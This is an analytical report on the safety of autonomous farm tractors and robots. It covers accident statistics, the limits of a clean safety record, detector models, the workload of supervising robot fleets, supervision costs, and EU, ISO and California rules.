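Regional lists give clearer shares of farm deaths by cause. *Canadian Agriculture Injury Reporting*, from the Ontario workplace safety organisation WSPS, counts 27 machine run-over deaths in the province from 2011 to 2020. It attributes 17% of Ontario's farm deaths in that decade to run-overs and 13% to rollovers. In *Fatal work-related farm injuries, by circumstance*, an older Canadian tabulation of 502 deaths, rollovers caused 21% and run-overs at least 16%. Indiana had 28 farm deaths in 2024, including seven from tractor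 rollovers (25%), four from run-overs (14%) and one from a fall from a tractor. The run-over share is fairly similar in all three places, while the rollover share varies a lot.

### What an empty seat prevents

The Indiana figures come from Purdue University's *2024 Indiana Farm Fatality Summary with Historical Overview* (2025), which lists every death its researchers found, with a few words on each. The table sorts the 28 deaths by whether the victim would have been in danger if nobody had been riding the machine. The right-hand column is a judgment because the descriptions are short.

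| What happened in Indiana in 2024 | Deaths | If nobody had been on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A tractor or mower overturned | 8 | Prevented |
| Someone fell from a tractor | 1 | Prevented |
| A combine caught fire, or a crop-dusting plane crashed | 2 | Probably prevented |
| A machine ran someone over | 4 | One prevented (a boy who fell from a front loader), the others probably not |
| A tractor and another vehicle collided | 2 | Unclear |
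| Grain, ammonia, a horse, a hay bale or a fall from a loft | 6 | Not prevented |
| An excavator incident, or no details | 5 | Unknown |

So driverless operation might have prevented about 12 of the 28 deaths. That probably overstates the benefit, because the tractors that kill people by overturning are mostly not the ones farmers automate. A *rollover protective structure* is a frame or strengthened cab that keeps an overturning tractor from crushing its driver. New tractors have been required to have one since 1985, and Purdue University names older tractors without them as a key hazard. McLaughlin also notes in *Most recent Pennsylvania farm fatality report identifies agricultural hazards* (2026) that overturn deaths most often happen on tractors without the structure. A farmer who fits a driverless kit to a modern tractor but still mows the ditch bank with a 1970 one therefore still faces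 the larger risk of the two.

Tractor deaths were also falling long before anyone sold a driverless kit. Farm tractors killed 2,165 workers from 1992 to 2001, or about 217 a year, according to *Leading sources of fatal occupational injuries in the agriculture, forestry, and fishing*. In 2018 they killed 146. A further fall in the late 2020s would therefore be weak evidence for driverless machines.

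Run-overs are the main danger that remains on a machine without a driver. Just over half of the Ontario run-over victims were aged 1 to 4 or at least 80. In the older Canadian data, 38% of deaths among children up to 14 happened when a driver ran over a child they couldn't see. A machine with cameras on every side may do better than a driver looking over one shoulder, or it may fail to recognise a toddler in tall grass. Another 26% of those children were extra riders, and a machine without a seat would prevent most such deaths. Schwab (2019), in *Extra Riders on Tractors Are a High Risk for Fatality*, attributes about a quarter of tractor deaths to run-overs and says that they usually involve an extra rider. If so, a machine that carries no one would prevent more run-overs than the Indiana list suggests.

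People who clear blockages and make repairs remain in danger too. In 2018, 25 of the 146 tractor deaths happened while the victim was constructing, repairing or cleaning something, and entanglement in machinery caused 9.8% of the older Canadian deaths. A driverless planter still clogs, and the person who walks out to unclog it may also face a new hazard, because the machine can start moving with nobody in the seat, perhaps on the command of someone in an office who doesn't know anyone is there.

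Driverless machines look more promising for preventing injuries that aren't fatal. Falls caused 29% of the farm injuries that kept American workers off the job in 2021 and 2022, according to NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. In RFD News' *Falls and Tractor Rollovers Continue Driving Farm Injuries and Deaths*, John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, points to falls while getting on and off tractors and equipment. Someone who climbs into the cab twice a week to recover a stranded machine has far fewer chances to fall than someone who climbs in and out all day.

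### Documented accidents

One death involving a tractor with nobody in the seat has an unusually clear official account. It happened on a New Zealand broccoli farm on 30 March 2013. The tractor crept along at about 0.3 km/h, pulling a trailer for the harvested broccoli, and a remote control system meant that nobody had to sit at the controls. WorkSafe's *Court Summary*, from the national workplace safety regulator, gives the sequence:

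1. A worker's job was to cut broccoli and to operate a remote switch at the back of the trailer when the tractor operator signalled. Someone asked him to stop the tractor so that workers could collect cut broccoli left behind.
2. He pressed the stop switch. Instead of stopping, the tractor accelerated to 6.7 km/h, about 22 times its normal speed.
3. He ran after it and tried to reach the controls by the steps on its left side.
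4. The left rear wheel caught him and pulled him to the ground, and the tractor ran over him.

It was the man's second day on the job. He was under the influence of alcohol and acting against instructions, according to the regulator's statement in Scoop's *Farm company fined over tractor death* (2014). But the company had no routine maintenance programme for the system, and it pleaded guilty to failing to take all practicable steps to keep him safe. WorkSafe recommended regular maintenance of the remote control parts, a switch that allows remote operation only in low gear, and an emergency stop on the trailer. The trailer already had a stop switch, so WorkSafe presumably meant one that works even when the remote control has failed.

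The worker was using the switch when the tractor ran away and he reacted immediately, so the attention problems seen in the laboratory played no part. The catch rate p was still zero, because catching an error takes a working stop as well as a person who notices. The worker's attempt to intervene then put him next to the wheel. RNZ's *$25,400 fine for remote-controlled tractor fatality* (2014) reports that the regulator's chief investigator drew the same lesson, that operators of remotely managed equipment need a way to stop it without anyone climbing on. The case is much weaker evidence about modern autonomous tractors, because nothing in the official account suggests that this one could detect people or choose its own path. It therefore can't help us estimate m, the rate of dangerous errors by a machine that does both.

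Press reports of a "driverless tractor" can describe a machine with no automation. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reproduces a news report from Cherokee County, Kansas, where a driverless Allis-Chalmers 190 hit a pickup truck and killed a 73-year-old man. The 190 is a model from the 1960s, so "driverless" almost certainly meant that nobody was in the seat of a runaway tractor.

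The news report doesn't explain why the tractor moved. One well-known cause is starting a tractor while standing beside it. Karsky explains in *Tractor Operation Safety* that the tractor lunges if it is in gear, and that people nearby may not get out of the way in time. The older Canadian data include 16 run-over deaths after such starts, and another 23 in which unmanned machinery ran someone over. A search of old news for driverless tractor deaths will therefore find many, but most of them involved conventional tractors.

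Clemson Agricultural Safety's *Ag Injury News Report* (2026) lists 70 headlines about American farm accidents from September 2025 to early October 2026, and none mentions a robot, a drone or an autonomous machine. The headlines cover overturned tractors, grain bins, augers and a hayride. This is only mildly reassuring, because the list is a selection of about seven stories per issue, and a headline such as "Boone County man run over by tractor" doesn't show whether the tractor was driving itself.

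Spray drones would make a useful comparison, because a remote pilot is in charge of each flight. Nobody is on board, so a crash like that of the Indiana crop-dusting plane would not kill the pilot. But the national death figures don't allow a comparison of rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 109 deaths from aircraft incidents across all industries, and doesn't separate drones from crewed aircraft or spraying from other flying. It also gives no flying hours, and wouldn't include a drone that hit a power line without killing a worker.

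### Why official counts can miss a robot accident

American data systems have only recently changed to pick up incidents with farm robots and autonomous machines, according to Shutske's *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*. The change came with a new version of the classification that officials use to code how each injury happened. The national census of workplace deaths has used it since the 2023 data, so an earlier robot death could easily look like any other tractor death in the records.

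The new codes will help slowly. The 2024 figures came out in February 2026, and at that pace deaths from the 2026 season will appear in early 2028. The summary tables also have no line for robots, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics prints a dash where numbers don't meet its publication criteria, so one or two robot deaths could be in the database without appearing in the published tables.

Missing accidents are a bigger problem than how accidents are coded. National figures often omit small farms, children and unpaid family workers, according to Purdue University. These groups include some of the people a driverless machine is most likely to hit, such as toddlers in a farmyard, who are not employees. Most Indiana farms do not have to report deaths or injuries to a central body, so the Purdue researchers rely partly on news stories and volunteer reports. Their summary gives two different totals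 for 2023, 15 and 8. Researchers in Pennsylvania have also relied on newspapers, and McLaughlin reports that they worry they are missing deaths as rural papers disappear.

Nonfatal injuries rarely appear in the accident record. Purdue University estimates that each year one in nine of Indiana's roughly 52,000 farms, or nearly 5,800, has an injury needing medical attention. In 2024 its researchers identified six serious nonfatal injuries, all by chance while looking for deaths.

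Research has done little to fill the gap. The Illinois review found that most of it concerns how machines sense obstacles. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), a paper archived by NIOSH's parent agency, presents findings from a 2022 workshop on why so few people study the injuries themselves: logistical barriers, companies' concerns about intellectual property, long timelines and a lack of money. The participants discussed a system that would track exposure as well as harmful events. One small step is a survey asking farmers about incidents, which was on the poster programme of a follow-up workshop in November 2026.

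### How little a clean season proves

Autonomous tractors from several manufacturers worked more than 1 million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times as many as in 2025, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop*. That figure comes without an accident count. If nobody died, how much could we conclude about the tractors' safety?

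The first step is to convert acres into hours. An eight-row planter with 30-inch rows covers a strip about 6.1 metres wide, so at 8 km/h it plants about 12 acres an hour, ignoring turns and refills. A tillage tool twice as wide would cover about 24. At an assumed average of 20 acres an hour, a million acres took 50,000 hours.

The next step uses the rule of 3 divided by n, which comes from a short calculation. If the true death rate is r per hour and deaths occur independently, the chance of no deaths in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

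e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

With 50,000 hours, the upper limit is 3/50,000, or 60 deaths per million hours.

For ordinary farm work, the National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives 459 preventable deaths in 4,400 million hours in 2024, a figure that includes forestry, fishing and hunting. That is 0.104 deaths per million hours. The clean season would therefore be compatible with a death rate almost 600 times the ordinary one. (With 10 acres an hour instead of 20, the limit would be 30 per million hours, which is still nearly 300 times as high.)

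Driverless tractors would need to run for about 29 million hours without a death to bring the upper limit on their death rate down to the ordinary rate. At 20 acres an hour, that is roughly 575 million acres. If the acreage kept tripling every year, the total would exceed that in spring 2032, though six more years of tripling seems very unlikely.

A test that requires 29 million hours without a death would fail most tractors with half the ordinary death rate. At that rate, 1.5 deaths would be expected over that period, and the chance of having none is e^(−1.5), or about 22%.

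The baseline is also a poor match because it covers every kind of farm work, and an hour with a tractor is probably deadlier than an hour of sorting apples. Suppose that tractors cause 40% of the deaths in 10% of the hours. The 40% is close to what Purdue University found in Indiana, but the 10% is invented. The rate with a tractor would then be about 0.42 deaths per million hours, and 7 million clean hours would be enough. But many of those deaths are of drivers, which an empty tractor avoids however badly it steers. If we compare only run-overs, and they are a quarter of tractor deaths, the requirement goes back up to 29 million hours. All these requirements are far above 50,000 hours.

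Counting injuries would give an answer much sooner. The National Safety Council estimates that 90,000 farm injuries needed medical advice in 2024, or about 20 per million hours. An injury-free record of 150,000 hours, or 3 million acres, would bring the upper limit down to that rate. The spring 2027 season alone could cover that many acres if the acreage triples again. But someone would have to record every injury, including, for example, an ankle the farmer sprains while freeing the planter. A low injury rate would also partly reflect that nobody was in the seat to be hurt, as with the driverless cars that had no passengers.

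Most of these tractors presumably had a person answering their alerts, so even a long record without accidents would give only the supervised accident rate, not m.

Shutske argues that hours of operation are only a start and that records should also show whether the machine encountered people or animals, whether its safety functions worked, whether there were close calls, and what the conditions were. Companies could pool these records anonymously by task and type of sensor, for example laser scanners on tractors doing tillage. By the same arithmetic, if tractors encountered people 3,000 times and detected them every time, the upper limit on the chance of missing someone would be about 1 in 1,000. A fleet near busy farmyards could collect 3,000 encounters in far fewer than 29 million hours, whereas a fleet in empty fields could run for years and provide almost no evidence about how it responds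 to people.

### Models in place of records

Engineers have to judge a new machine before it has an accident record. They usually ask experts to score how likely and how severe each possible accident is, and the scores vary widely. Aby's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the current methods used to improve the safety of autonomous agricultural machines* (2024), had participants score 24 accident scenarios from 0 to 5. Their probability scores had an average standard deviation of 1.25, so two experts could easily differ by more than a point on the same accident. A more quantitative method reduced the spread to almost zero in three scenarios. Closer agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, however, and Aby concedes that both methods suffer from the lack of data on new machines.

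A probabilistic model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, modelled a robot that shines ultraviolet light on strawberry plants at night to control mildew. The light harms human eyes. An earlier hazard study found that the risk is greatest when a person approaches from the side as the robot moves between rows. If the robot detects the person only at very close range, it turns off the light too late.

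The model has three main parts, which represent the person, the robot and the detector. Time advances in steps, and at each step each part may change state with a set probability:

- The person starts out of range and may move through a green zone (more than 7 metres from the robot) and a yellow zone (3 to 7 metres) into a red zone (under 3 metres).
- The robot alternates between working along a row and moving to the next one, and spends ten times as long on the first. It pauses if the detector finds someone in the green or yellow zone.
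- The detector may notice the person in either of those zones. A high-performance detector succeeds 99% of the time in both. A normal one succeeds 40% of the time in the green zone and 70% in the yellow zone. A broken or missing one never does.

In the model, an injury occurs when the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. Someone determined to reach the robot always moves closer. Someone aware of the risk enters the green and yellow zones with a probability of 0.5 each and the red zone with a probability of 0.3, so the chance that they walk straight in is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5%. For a less aware person, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 24.5%. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of injury by working through every possible sequence of states, without random trials.

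Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. A normal detector reduced it by a factor of about 10, and a high-performance one by about 100. Greater awareness also helped, but not enough to make the risk acceptable without a good detector. Warning signs are therefore weaker protection than a good detector.

These ratios are more useful than the probabilities themselves, because Adam and colleagues assumed the inputs and did not measure them on a farm. In the model, the detector's chance of spotting a person also depends only on the zone the person is in. In reality, misses are probably correlated. A camera that can't pick out a dark coat at 8 metres will often miss it at 5 metres too, which would make the normal detector less protective than modelled. But treating every entry into the red zone as an injury is pessimistic, since harm from the light depends on how long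 exposure lasts.

The model also assumes that a person is already near the robot, so turning its result into an accident rate requires knowing how often that happens. With the best detector, the probability of injury would be roughly 0.001 per encounter. At that probability, one encounter every 1,000 hours would mean 1 injury per million hours, and one every 10 hours would mean 100. Both frequencies are invented, but Shutske's encounter logs would supply real ones.

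The model assumes that nobody supervises the robot. As a rough estimate, if a person watching the cameras stopped the robot in half of the cases that a normal detector misses, injuries would fall by half. Replacing the normal detector with the high-performance one cuts them by about 90%. To match that, the supervisor would have to catch about 90% of the people the normal detector misses, at night and without an alert from the robot.

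## One person supervising several farm robots

Manufacturers sell driverless tractors on the promise that the farmer can do something else while they run. PTx's *OutRun Retrofit Autonomy Kit* suggests planting, tending seed supplies or "showing up at baseball games". John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* suggests that one person manage several machines. The number of dangerous errors that person catches depends on what the machine reports and how many other machines need attention at the same time.

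### From the field boundary to the restart

With OutRun, Agco's retrofit kit, the farmer and the tractor divide a tillage job roughly as follows:

1. **Setting the boundary.** The farmer drives once around the field by hand to record its edge. According to PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, the farmer can then view the boundary and adjust it before engaging the system. The farmer also marks trees, waterways, and zones where the tractor must slow down or stay out.
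2. **Checking the field.** The farmer looks over the ground, in person or through the tractor's cameras.
3. **Starting.** The farmer switches the tractor to autonomous mode and leaves. A phone app shows live video in all directions.
4. **Stopping.** When the radar or laser sensors pick up an obstacle, the tractor slows down, and it stops if the obstacle doesn't clear the path, as Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* explains.
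5. **Restarting.** The app sends an alert. AgWeb's *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm* says that the farmer can override the stop if needed.

So with OutRun it is the farmer who decides that an obstacle alert is false, probably from a phone and possibly from another county.

John Deere's own autonomous tractor handles the second step differently. According to the company, it scans for obstacles, signals "all clear" if it finds none, and then starts work automatically. As with OutRun, alerts and live video go to the farmer's phone. Checking by scan or camera before the start mainly protects people near the tractor when it sets off. It can't confirm that the whole field is empty, because a square field of 54 hectares, a typical size in the American Midwest, is about 735 metres across, and someone can walk into it an hour after the start.

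Carbon Robotics sells an autonomous tractor kit for which the company's staff, rather than the farmer, handle restarts. Trained staff monitor the tractors from a remote operations centre and deal with stops, for example for a coyote or an irrigation pipe, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. They can also drive the tractor past the obstacle remotely, as the company told AgWeb in *Carbon Robotics adds autonomous tractor solution*. A company employee therefore judges whether the alert is false.

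Supervision by Carbon's staff and supervision by the farmer each have advantages. Carbon's staff can steer the tractor, which could raise h. They also have no fertilizer to spread at the same time, and the laboratory volunteers who caught failures best were those with no other task. The farmer knows the local hazards, such as the neighbour's dog, which likes that corner of the field.

A supervisor who judges 97.5% of real alerts correctly can still cause accidents by restarting the tractor after the others. Suppose a tractor sends two obstacle alerts an hour, and one in 50 is for a real person or animal. That is 40 real alerts per 1,000 hours. If the supervisor wrongly dismisses one of the 40 and the tractor then hits whatever was there, supervision adds 1 accident per 1,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but they give the same h as the two invented cases at the start. A tractor that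 stops again when the obstacle is still there would prevent most of these accidents, so an override should clear one alert without switching off the sensors.

Some stops are not caused by obstacles. The Ledford family in Illinois used OutRun to pull a chisel plow over 1,200 acres. AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap* reports that three or four times the tractor planned a path too close to the boundary, stopped, and sent an alert, and someone had to drive out and reboot it. Kyle Ledford was more hesitant about wet spots, because a farmer would steer around them and the tractor might not.

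In the grain cart version of OutRun, several people can command the same machine. Any harvester operator in the field can call the nearest cart, and so can truck drivers and others who have the app. If a truck driver calls a cart, its movement could surprise somebody standing beside it who thinks the harvester operator is in charge.

Remote supervision also needs a connection. Farm Show reports that once the tractor has its map, it doesn't need the internet, which helps in places without phone coverage. Without coverage, though, a farmer who has gone home presumably gets neither the alert nor the video. Safety then depends entirely on the tractor's own detection while it is moving, and if it stops, it stays stopped until somebody notices.

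### How many robots one person can handle

If each of n robots needs help once every T minutes, and each request takes s minutes to deal with, the supervisor is busy for this share of the time:

ρ = n × s / T

If each robot sends a request every 30 minutes and each request takes 3 minutes to handle, five robots take up 5 × 3/30 = 50% of the supervisor's time. Nine robots take up 90%, and ten take up all of it.

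Waiting times grow much faster than workload, because requests don't arrive in an orderly row. If they come at random and vary in length in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait before the supervisor gets to a request is

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

That gives a wait of 3 minutes with five robots and 27 minutes with nine, so an 80% larger fleet makes the wait nine times as long.

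This formula is too pessimistic for a small fleet. It assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already stuck, but a stopped robot can't have a new problem. If each robot needs help after an average of 30 minutes of running, requests slow down as more robots wait, which partly limits the queue. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Robots | Supervisor busy, requests at a constant rate | Average wait | Supervisor busy, stopped robots send no new requests | Average wait |
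|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3 min | 44% | 1.4 min |
| 7 | 70% | 7 min | 59% | 2.5 min |
| 9 | 90% | 27 min | 73% | 4.2 min |

A real fleet should usually be closer to the right-hand columns, except when one cause stops many robots at once. If satellite positioning fails across the whole farm and all nine robots stop, the last one waits 24 minutes even if every restart takes exactly 3 minutes.

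These waits mostly lead to lost work rather than injuries. The accident risk comes from the supervisor having less time to watch the robots. With five robots and the constant request rate, half of the supervisor's time is left for watching, which is 10% of each hour per robot if divided equally. With nine robots it is about 1%, or 40 seconds an hour. When a robot is about to hit something it hasn't detected, the danger may be visible on screen for only a few seconds, so the chance that the supervisor is looking at the right picture is roughly 1 in 10 with five robots and 1 in 90 with nine. Showing every camera at once would improve these odds a little, but complacency would worsen them, because the figures assume that the supervisor spends every free minute watching.

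So p for undetected errors is close to zero in a large fleet, even with a conscientious supervisor. The supervisor can still respond to the robots' requests, but a growing queue may make those responses less careful. Someone with four stopped robots waiting has a reason to only glance at each picture before tapping "continue".

The request rate varies greatly between machines, so nine robots is not a general limit. At an assumed 20 acres an hour, the Ledfords' 1,200 acres would have taken 60 hours, which puts their boundary stops 15 to 20 hours apart. This counts only one kind of fault, and there may have been other alerts. Each stop required a trip to the tractor. If a trip took 40 minutes (an invented figure), the trips would have taken up about 4% of the tractor's hours, less than half the 10% in the example. But a person driving to a stranded tractor can't watch video from the others.

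*HFHa team initiate discussions to create industry guide for autonomous vehicles* (2019), from Harper Adams University in Britain, describes one way to reduce the number of requests to the supervisor. The university's test tractor used to stop and turn itself off whenever it detected an obstacle. Engineers changed it to slow down when something was four metres ahead and pause when something was one metre from its wheels. If it pauses for a passing deer, the tractor, not the supervisor, now determines when the deer has gone. This saves the supervisor time and removes one chance to make a mistake, but it makes safety depend on the tractor getting that decision right.

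### Sound alerts in a simulated control centre

Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, tested how a robot fleet should get a busy person's attention. The 13 participants came from a university and had an average robotics experience of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. On a screen in front of them, five coloured triangles representing small robots moved up and down crop rows. They also had word-search puzzles to solve, which stood in for a farm supervisor's other work.

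Each run lasted about eight minutes and contained 15 failures. In five, a robot ran into the crop, in five it met an obstacle it could drive around, and in five it could not continue without a person in the field. The participant said which robot to fix, learned what was wrong, and gave the matching spoken command, such as "navigate around". Each participant did four runs in random order. The system announced failures with coded noises in one run, such as a siren for the red robot, with short phrases in another ("Error at red"), and with full sentences in a third. The remaining run had no sound, so participants had to keep glancing at the screen.

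| Alert | Easy to diagnose and fix (1 to 7) | Overwhelming (1 to 7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded noises | 5.54 | 2.62 | 1.49 |
| Short phrases | 6.54 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.85 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| No sound | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.44 |

People clearly preferred short phrases, and the differences in their ratings were statistically significant. Full sentences annoyed them, partly because they tried to answer before the system had finished talking and then had to repeat themselves. In the puzzle, participants found 20% more words with short phrases than with no sound, but differences as large as those among the four conditions would often arise by chance (p = 0.78). Kamboj and colleagues list improved productivity among the paper's contributions, but their data don't support that. With only 13 participants and a speech recogniser that sometimes misheard them,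 the study could also have missed a real improvement.

The study's main limitation as evidence about accidents is that the robots detected and reported every failure themselves. The type of failure also determined the right command, and a wrong command could not hurt anybody. So the experiment did not measure how often people catch errors that the robot misses, or how often they restart a robot when they shouldn't. Failures also occurred about every half-minute, far more often than a farmer would tolerate. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a supervisor with other work to do should get a short spoken alert, not just a coloured dot on a screen.

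### What constant attendance costs

Economists at Harper Adams University have studied how much supervision a farm can afford. In their analysis of the university's Hands Free Hectare project, which grew wheat and barley with autonomous equipment, they assumed that a person attends to the machines for 10% of the time the machines are in the field. That figure is an assumption about reliable machines, not a measured average.

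Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, examined how the cost of wheat would change if a regulator required more attendance by the supervisor. Their model finds the most profitable plan for a farm in the English West Midlands, given its land, labour and machines. They compared attendance levels of 10%, 50% and 100%. At 50%, the supervisor has to be at the field but can do other work half the time.

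On a 66-hectare farm, the average size for that region, constant attendance made wheat more expensive to grow with robots than with ordinary tractors and drivers. On a 500-hectare farm, the robots still saved about £11 per ton. The rule therefore removes most of the benefit for small and medium farms and gives large ones another reason to expand.

Large farms do better in the model because it requires only one supervisor, however many robots are in the field. Splitting one person's attention among three robot combines saves a farm money, but it also lowers p. A regulator who wanted the supervisor to catch undetected errors would also have to limit the number of robots per person, and large farms would then lose much of their advantage.

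Fencing is an alternative to having a person watch the robots, but it costs far more. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated that deer fencing would cost £9,070 for a four-hectare field and about £136,050 for the 66-hectare farm, which more than tripled the farm's investment in crop production.

Some supervision is profitable even when no rule requires it. In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022) found that the most profitable level ranged from 13% to 85% of field time, depending on how often the robots needed help, where the supervisor was, and how many robots were working. If a robot gets stuck often enough, it is cheaper to keep someone at the field than to send them out each time. But the most profitable level of supervision may be higher or lower than the level that prevents the most accidents.

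American results are less favourable to autonomy, even with little supervision. In *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines*, Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025) modelled a 2,610-hectare corn and soybean farm in Indiana. In the scenario they considered most likely in the short term, each machine needed six minutes of human intervention per hour. Hired labour fell from 1,536 hours to 131, but the farm earned $63 per hectare less than with drivers, mostly because of the manufacturer's subscription fees. Without those fees, it earned about $5 per hectare more. If the farm could not hire anyone, autonomy was better by about $1,550 per hectare, because a conventional farm would have left more than half of its land unplanted. A rule requiring constant attendance would make such a farm find a worker it cannot hire.

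Robots can also increase the time skilled people spend on supervision. In *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding*, Maritan, Spykman and colleagues (2025) modelled a conventional and an organic sugar beet farm in Bavaria that used the FarmDroid, a solar-powered weeding robot. Both farms needed more skilled labour because someone had to supervise the robot, move it between fields and rescue it. The robot still paid off on the organic farm because it replaced a lot of hand weeding. But a farm family that hires fewer weeders and spends more evenings tending the robot may be more tired when an alert arrives.

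None of these models include accidents, but their wage figures allow a rough estimate of what it costs to prevent one. Strine and colleagues assume that hired labour costs $30 an hour, so raising attendance from 10% to 100% for a single machine adds $27 per machine hour, or $27,000 per 1,000 hours. For the poor machine in invented case 1, watching prevents a net 5 accidents in that time, at a cost of $5,400 each. That is cheap for preventing an injury but expensive for preventing a bent gate. For the good machine in invented case 2, spending the same $27,000 leads to 0.7 more accidents.

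### What the rules ask for

The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation is the first European law to cover "autonomous mobile machinery". The term means a mobile machine with a mode in which it ensures its own safe operation wherever it drives and works, without an operator's constant involvement. Many member states have required a supervisor on site under the 2006 directive because they interpret the phrase "driver in control" as requiring one.

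The new regulation replaces the driver with a *supervisory function*, a remote link through which a supervisor receives information and alerts and can command the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The machine may accept these commands only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate.

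These conditions deal with several of the problems above. They rule out a restart from a phone that shows no picture, and apparently also an override that switches off the obstacle sensors. A tractor couldn't keep working without a connection to its supervisor. The supervisor could drive it remotely to move it out of danger, but not to do a whole job. The regulation doesn't require anyone to watch all the time, though, so it relies on the machine to detect people and limits the harm a supervisor can do. In terms of the sum, it does more to reduce h than to raise p.

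Tractors have their own European law, Regulation 167/2013, which doesn't address autonomous vehicles, so the new rules fit a purpose-built weeding robot better than a driverless tractor. Robots whose safety systems rely on machine learning count as high-risk and will need official certification.

The international standard for automated farm machines, ISO 18497, has had four parts since 2024. They cover general design principles and vocabulary, systems that protect people and obstacles, the zones in which a machine may operate, and methods for verifying that these measures work. An earlier edition, which Germany adopted in 2019, specified obstacle detection, an alarm when an unexpected person or animal appears, a maximum speed, and a shutdown if the machine loses contact with its operator. It also restricted how the machine could be started, for example by allowing only an operator on site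 to start it.

Some makers have instead used a standard for driverless industrial trucks. FarmDroid first certified its robot this way, which limited it to 0.3 metres per second. At that speed it travels only 3 metres in 10 seconds, so even a slow human response could come in time, but few tractor owners would accept such a low speed.

Piovaccari and colleagues cite no accident figures to support either the regulation or the ISO standard. The evidence they discuss comes from tests. A Japanese protocol places a standard obstacle, representing a seated person, in front of and behind a tractor. A French protocol uses a heated dummy of a child, either standing in the crop or lying down in one of two directions. It also includes separate sensor tests with the standard obstacle in artificial fog and rain. The French test is closer to the situation a farmer would worry about most, a toddler in tall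 grass.

Passing such a test is encouraging, but a few trials reveal little about rare misses. If the robot stopped in all ten trials at each of the three dummy positions, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The test also doesn't cover a person running out from behind a hedge. Still, failing the test reveals a weakness before the robot has hurt anyone, which an accident record can't do.

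Australia's grain industry chose a code of practice instead of a new law. In 2021, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues described the plan for the code by Grain Producers Australia, a growers' organisation, and the machinery makers' association, with John Deere, Agco and others taking part. A government-endorsed code defines workplace safety duties, and courts can admit it as evidence. The plan covered training, maintenance, operation and incident reporting for driverless machines on large crop farms.

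The drafters modeled their code on the Western Australian mining code, which recommends keeping driverless machines away from people and other vehicles. The mining code requires a means of manual control in emergencies but does not require a supervisor on site. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues give no accident figures for either code. They point out that mine operators control who enters, while a farmer may well meet unexpected people or animals in a field. Keeping people away is therefore harder on a farm, so safety depends more on the machine's sensors.

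Their paper comes closest to an accident record in its discussion of milking robots, which cows enter without a person present. Almost 30 years of use suggest that these robots raise no safety concerns for workers beyond those that the rules for industrial robots already cover. This is useful evidence that a farm machine can work safely without supervision, but milking robots, unlike field robots, stay in one place. California still requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment, under a rule it wrote for an earlier generation of machines.

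## California's rule that a tractor must have an operator

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The operator may ride somewhere other than the normal seat if the controls are within reach. The rule allows a tractor to steer itself as long as someone is at the controls.

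California first required an operator on moving tractors around 1960, according to Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*. The present wording dates from 1977. Federal law has no equivalent requirement. Berg was a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces the rule. A separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, writes such rules.

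The farm news service Agri-Pulse describes the rule as a response to rollovers and to drivers jumping off moving machines, which killed or injured field workers. In the 1970s, a tractor with an empty seat had nobody steering it, so keeping the driver in place protected everyone nearby. An operator on board a self-steering tractor may still protect people on the ground, but is also the person most likely to die if it overturns.

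Some slow machines have exceptions. Seedling planters and similar equipment moving at 2 mph or less need only a stop control at the operator's work station. Furrow-guided equipment may run with the operator off the machine under these conditions:

- The operator has a good view of its path and of any employees nearby.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet from the controls and can reach them without climbing.
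- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph.

At that speed, a person can catch up with the machine at a normal walking pace. The exception therefore depends on the machine staying slow, and the New Zealand broccoli tractor did not stay slow. The exception doesn't cover a tractor that steers by camera or satellite, however slowly it moves.

### The first petition

In November 2018, AEM, the manufacturers' association, submitted Petition 571, which would have let autonomous machines run with nobody on board as long as users followed the manufacturer's instructions. Berg (2019), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, reports that Cal/OSHA asked AEM for eight kinds of information, including injuries during development and commercial use. AEM supplied none of it and said the data did not exist.

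Cal/OSHA also consulted Stavros Vougioukas, who develops farm robots at the University of California, Davis. Vougioukas wasn't sure that the sensors would protect a worker who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree, and thought a human driver still needed to ride along. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board denied the petition in May 2019. In a later decision, it said that Cal/OSHA had found "a dearth of empirical study" on the equipment's safety.

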